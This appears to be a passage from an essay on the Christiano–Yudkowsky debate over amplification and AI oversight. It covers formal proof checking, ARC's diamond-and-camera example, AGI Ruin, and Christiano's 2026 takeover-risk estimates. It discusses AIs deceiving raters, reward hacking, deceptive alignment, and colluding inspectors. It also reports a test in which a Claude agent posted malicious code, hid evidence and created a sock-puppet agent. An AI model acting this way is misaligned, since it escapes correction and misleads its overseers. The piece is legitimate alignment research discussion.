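
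The two projects are strong evidence for Christiano's claim that people could easily distribute formal knowledge. However, the first attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem shows that capable agents can fail at this until they have a good way to organize the work.

They are weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's Hessian-free challenge, which was about agents that start out knowing only arithmetic, work for a day, and have to invent something new. Claude already knew a great deal of mathematics. It also used about six billion tokens, the short units of text that models read and write. That is about 200,000 tokens for each intermediate theorem, the length of a substantial book, so the subproblems were not small by the standards of 2018.

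Mathematicians had also supplied the ideas and done much of the splitting. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, Claude followed a 1995 account of the argument by Wiles and Richard Taylor instead of the more modern proof that Buzzard was formalizing. These projects did not depend on AI systems discovering new mathematics, although AI systems can do that too.

### What a proof checker replaces

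Much of the 2018 dispute was about who could judge the group's work. In these projects, Lean judged it, accepting a proof only if every step followed from the axioms and earlier theorems.

A checker like this stops errors from multiplying. If each of 29,500 theorems had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects a wrong proof, and the agent tries again. The MAKER system needed repeated votes to get the same protection on a much simpler task.

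Obfuscated arguments also fail against Lean, because someone defending a false claim must eventually write out every step, and Lean checks them all. Barnes and Christiano had noted that debaters can write out their entire arguments for a checker if there is enough computing power to check that many steps. They imagined a model trained to imitate a human checker, which could make mistakes. Formal mathematics already has an exact checker, and it takes little enough computing power to run on 13 million lines.

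Even the X-and-only-X problem nearly disappears for formal proofs, because mathematicians want little from them except validity. As long as the checker is sound and runs in isolation, the proof author's other aims hardly matter.

People still have to check that the agents proved the right statement. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement fits on one line, and 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that it matched the version in Lean's standard mathematical library. A mistaken definition in the middle of the proof couldn't have made the final theorem false. The classification is harder to check because its statement has to define whole families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If one of those definitions were wrong, Lean could accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement.

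This remaining job is small in mathematics but very large in almost every other field. For the transit system, the group would need a formal statement of what makes a design good for the city, and writing it would mean solving most of the alignment problem.

The proofs therefore show how much a group can accomplish, but they are almost no evidence of whether its members' good intentions carry over to the group as a whole. If a few of the agents had tried to prove something false, Lean would have rejected their proofs, and the finished theorem would be just as true. Yudkowsky had made the same point about AlphaGo.

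### One long run

A hard problem can also be given whole to a single model, an alternative to splitting that neither side discussed much in 2018. A single model can now work on one task for hours, referring to its notes and earlier results. Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Christiano wanted short pieces of work partly because nobody could collect enough examples of longer ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't need those examples when a computer can check the result of a task, such as whether a program passes its tests. The model can then learn to work for longer than any person has demonstrated.

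A single run also avoids the time that new members spend catching up, which was the reason for the commenter's doubts about scientists with ten minutes each. It can also combine facts that seem unimportant on their own, whereas a group may leave them scattered among its members, as most groups did in Anthropic's tests of shared decisions.

Christiano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem, and they expected the distilled model to find shortcuts that avoid working piece by piece. In their plan, though, the model would learn from a group that had worked in small steps. A model that learns from final results can acquire the same kind of shortcut without anyone having worked through the steps.

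The two approaches can work together, as they did for Fermat's Last Theorem, where each agent did long stretches of work within a larger team. But splitting a task into small steps gives overseers something to check when they can't judge the result. If one long run does the job better, developers have a reason to give up those steps, and Christiano thought that a safe method needed to be nearly as fast as its rivals.

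In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued that developers should still build systems out of reasoning steps that people can understand, because systems that learn only from results have an incentive to game whatever measures those results. Ought's experiments the following year suggested that visible steps could also improve accuracy, but the models it used were far too weak to work alone for hours.

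## How the two sides' positions changed after 2018

Christiano had moved on from amplification well before any model could work alone for hours. In 2021 he left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's first technical report, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", on how to make a model's answers reflect its internal knowledge.

### A diamond and a photograph

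In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. The AI learns to predict what the camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may know the diamond is gone, but the people still see a diamond.

They could train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" using cases where they are sure of the answer. But the AI could do equally well in this training by reporting what it knows or by working out what a person watching the screen would believe and saying that. The answers differ only when people are fooled, and people can't supply the right answer in those cases.

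Amplification helps up to a point. A person with many assistants might notice the edge of the photograph, and could then train the AI on harder cases. But ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, where training gives the AI knowledge that no team of people and assistants could reach with reasonable resources. The AI could then get a perfect score by predicting what the team would believe. Christiano already had a reason to doubt that more help would always be enough, because in the 2020 trial of debate nobody could find the flaw in some arguments.

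He had already encountered this problem in 2018, when he suggested training a second model to explain an agent's actions but had no way to check what the explanations left out. ARC later made this problem its main subject.

In December 2022 Christiano discussed his views with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. He described a simple plan in which people rate a sample of a model's decisions with the help of AI assistants, and the model is trained on the ratings. He saw two main ways it could fail. The ratings might not be good enough, or the model might earn high ratings only so that it could pursue its own goals later. The assistants help only with the first problem, so even excellent oversight would not be enough by itself.

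In the version they discussed, the planner and the assistant are parts of one network and see the same data, so the assistant could in principle draw on everything the planner knows. Christiano said his own research was about cases where the planner understands what a plan will do but the assistant fails to use that understanding when it answers questions.

Alfour worried more that even a well-aligned model might become part of a larger system of tools and other models that nobody had aligned. Christiano called this "buck-passing." If an AI is hard to align only because it will build or join something else that is hard to align, he argued, somebody still has to say where the real difficulty lies. In 2018, a commenter had made nearly the same complaint about Christiano's own plan.

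Christiano and Alfour agreed that a model working with even a pencil and paper can think in ways that the model alone can't, and that such a system might in principle set out to disempower everyone without the model representing that fact internally. This is close to Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. But Christiano didn't think it was the most urgent problem. He expected that by the time it became severe, AI systems would understand it much better than people do, so he thought people should concentrate on aligning those systems.

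### Why people stopped discussing the older proposals

The commenter who found almost no recent mention of security amplification or meta-execution suggested three explanations. Perhaps people no longer considered the problem important, or it was too hard and nobody had new ideas, or there were too many approaches for the number of researchers. One reader answered that the proposals sounded like building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

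That is Yudkowsky's argument from 2018, and it evidently persuaded at least one reader, but it doesn't explain why the field as a whole lost interest. Christiano had given up only on meta-execution as a complete method. The program also shrank for more ordinary reasons. The experiments with people had gone slowly, its main advocate had changed subjects, and language models gave researchers many other things to test. The decline is decent evidence that amplification was hard to turn into a productive research program, but poor evidence about whether a carefully built group of good agents would stay good.

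### Yudkowsky's list

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 points about why he expected artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Several of the points are relevant to amplification, though the list doesn't mention it.

The most relevant points concern human judgment. People who rate a model's answers make mistakes, many of them predictable. A model that learns to predict the ratings as well as possible will learn the mistakes too, and a powerful model that maximizes the ratings will exploit those mistakes. More data of the same kind won't help, because a model can also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters.

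Yudkowsky also kept his view of imitation, although Christiano thought language models had made that view look worse. Yudkowsky argued that words record only the surface of human thought, so a system trained on them can't become powerful unless it contains some intelligence of its own that figures out how people think. He argued that such a system is no longer really imitating people.

Yudkowsky said less about combining agents. His closest point was about having AIs check each other. If an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects the designs of one that secretly wants staples, the designer could commit to sharing the universe with any inspector that lets its designs through. Yudkowsky thought that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as one agent in this way. He excluded human-level agents from this example because they can't verify each other's commitments.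 The argument therefore has little bearing on Christiano's helpers, who were supposed to be weak and well-meaning. It matters more for the later rounds of amplification, and for any plan that relies on strong models to supervise each other.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous is too weak to prevent somebody else from building a dangerous one, which also makes it hard to stop at the early rounds. A group of weak agents would have to become powerful to be of much use, and its members' weakness would then no longer keep anyone safe.

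On corrigibility, he replaced the example of a mind that believes 51 is prime with one that learns arithmetic in general but has to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. He thought training might produce this answer on familiar problems but expected it to fail on unfamiliar ones. He added that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down.

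Yudkowsky's estimate of the chances of success changed most. In 2018 he thought that problems like X-and-only-X might add two years to a careful project, and he set out conditions under which Christiano's plan would interest him. By 2022 he thought that nobody had a real plan. He said he would accept even an AI that could do some decisive task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He still believed that a solution existed, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he didn't expect them to find the solution in time and get it right on the first attempt that mattered.

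### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered later that month with a list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there might be no consensus about the danger until it was already serious. But he thought Yudkowsky was much more confident in many of his conclusions than the arguments justified. He argued that even if people have only one chance to get alignment right in a dangerous system, they can still learn a great deal from failures in weaker ones.

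Christiano was more specific in the conversation with Alfour. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies worked. If deceptive alignment turned out to be a real problem, he gave a better than even chance that they could study that too. He imagined an experiment in which an overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats. The AI behaves well as it gets smarter, until one day it can disable the overseer and does so, with no earlier failed attempts. Christiano expected a result like this to persuade the leading companies to slow down. He guessed that warning signs would delay them by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical bad case.

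An exchange from 2021 shows that little of Christiano's optimism depended on amplification or anything like it. He had described an AI that deceives its users and resists correction as an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Yudkowsky found this bizarre, since both of them thought that optimizing hard for almost any goal leads to such behavior by default. Christiano changed the wording. He also said that his hopes for new alignment techniques lowered his estimate of the total risk by perhaps 25% to 50%. More of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came from thinking that "winging it" would probably work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

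### What the laboratories kept

The idea of helping people judge work they couldn't judge alone has lasted better than the loop it came from. Google DeepMind calls it "amplified oversight" in its 2025 plan for the safety of advanced AI. The plan's first author, Rohin Shah, had summarized the 2018 dispute in his newsletter. The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first aims to produce an aligned model, using amplified oversight and training that makes the model more robust. The second uses monitoring and access restrictions to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway.

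DeepMind would not need the second line if it were relying on an induction like Christiano's, in which an aligned model reliably produces an aligned successor. The plan treats better oversight as a way to make alignment more likely.

Anthropic's work on debate has a similarly limited aim, which is to help a human judge choose the true answer more often. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* traces this work back to a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei. Achieving that aim would not show whether the debaters want to help, or whether a model trained on the judge's verdicts would.

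The people doing this work don't present it as a solution. Evhub, the Anthropic researcher whose essay revived the inductive argument, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a typical person would reach. But he was very worried about future models.

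### Where Yudkowsky stands now

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that the title holds if the builders use anything like current methods. In *The Problem*, a shorter statement written with colleagues (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), they also expect superintelligence to lead to human extinction if it is built with anything like the field's present understanding, but they argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. Yudkowsky, who in 2018 was asking what a technical plan would have to achieve, now puts his hope in stopping work on superintelligence.

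Yudkowsky still argues about oversight. In August 2026 he debated it for 90 minutes with Irving, who had become chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superintelligence was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving raised his hand high in response, as they were using a higher hand to show stronger disagreement.

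### Christiano's warning

Christiano has become far more alarmed. In December 2021 he told Filan that the possibility of failing to align AI made humanity's future perhaps 10% to 20% worse in expectation. He gave a 5% to 10% chance that within ten years AI would make most human work much faster and then take over most jobs. He thought the chance of such a transformation might take 40 years to reach 50%. He expected the change to be gradual, with people understanding less and less of what was going on.

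In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, where he serves on the committee that oversees safety. He explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and cautioned that these figures were subjective beliefs and didn't come from a model.

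Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by warning of "a high risk" that AI would take over within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person trying to stop them would be about as effective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

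Christiano's 15% estimate in September allowed for the possibility that companies or governments would slow down, while his 50% estimate assumed they wouldn't, so the difference doesn't mean his estimate had risen. His one-year estimate did go up. In an interview the same month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and he saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course.

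He gave two causes, one of which is speed. AI may soon be able to do all AI research, and he thought the following six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind current language models. In 2021 he had expected one to five years between AI that doubled human productivity and AI that made human labor obsolete, and guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. The two forecasts use different milestones, but Christiano has clearly moved toward Yudkowsky's expectation of faster progress.

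The other cause is that companies use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano had long considered this a theoretical possibility, and he thought recent incidents showed it was more than that. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from the lectures. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainers got in its way, it tried to hide the evidence and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

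This explanation fits both Christiano's 2018 view that specific optimization pressures cause misalignment and Yudkowsky's warning that careless developers would reward whatever they could test. It has much less to do with the bureaucracy argument, because the individual agent already behaves badly before anyone combines it with others. Christiano is therefore not conceding that good agents make bad groups when he expresses alarm. Companies mostly didn't adopt the cautious method he was defending.

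He also doesn't describe amplification as the solution. His September statement calls for stronger safeguards, slower development where necessary and shared standards, and doesn't mention amplification. According to Patel's summary, he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. This is a little like the earlier inductive argument, since each generation would help with the next. But amplification was supposed to be the method itself, and the models would now be searching for a method that nobody has yet.

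He would rather not depend on that, and wants companies to stop work on better algorithms "right now", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He told Patel that they should first be able to protect their models and research secrets from theft, because otherwise they might be unable to slow down later, when they most need to.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) commented that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Much of the change in Christiano's outlook seems to come from how soon he expects dangerous systems and how companies train them. He and Yudkowsky now both want AI companies to stop some of what they are doing, but they still disagree about what those companies could achieve. Christiano joined the board because he believes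 OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it responded well.
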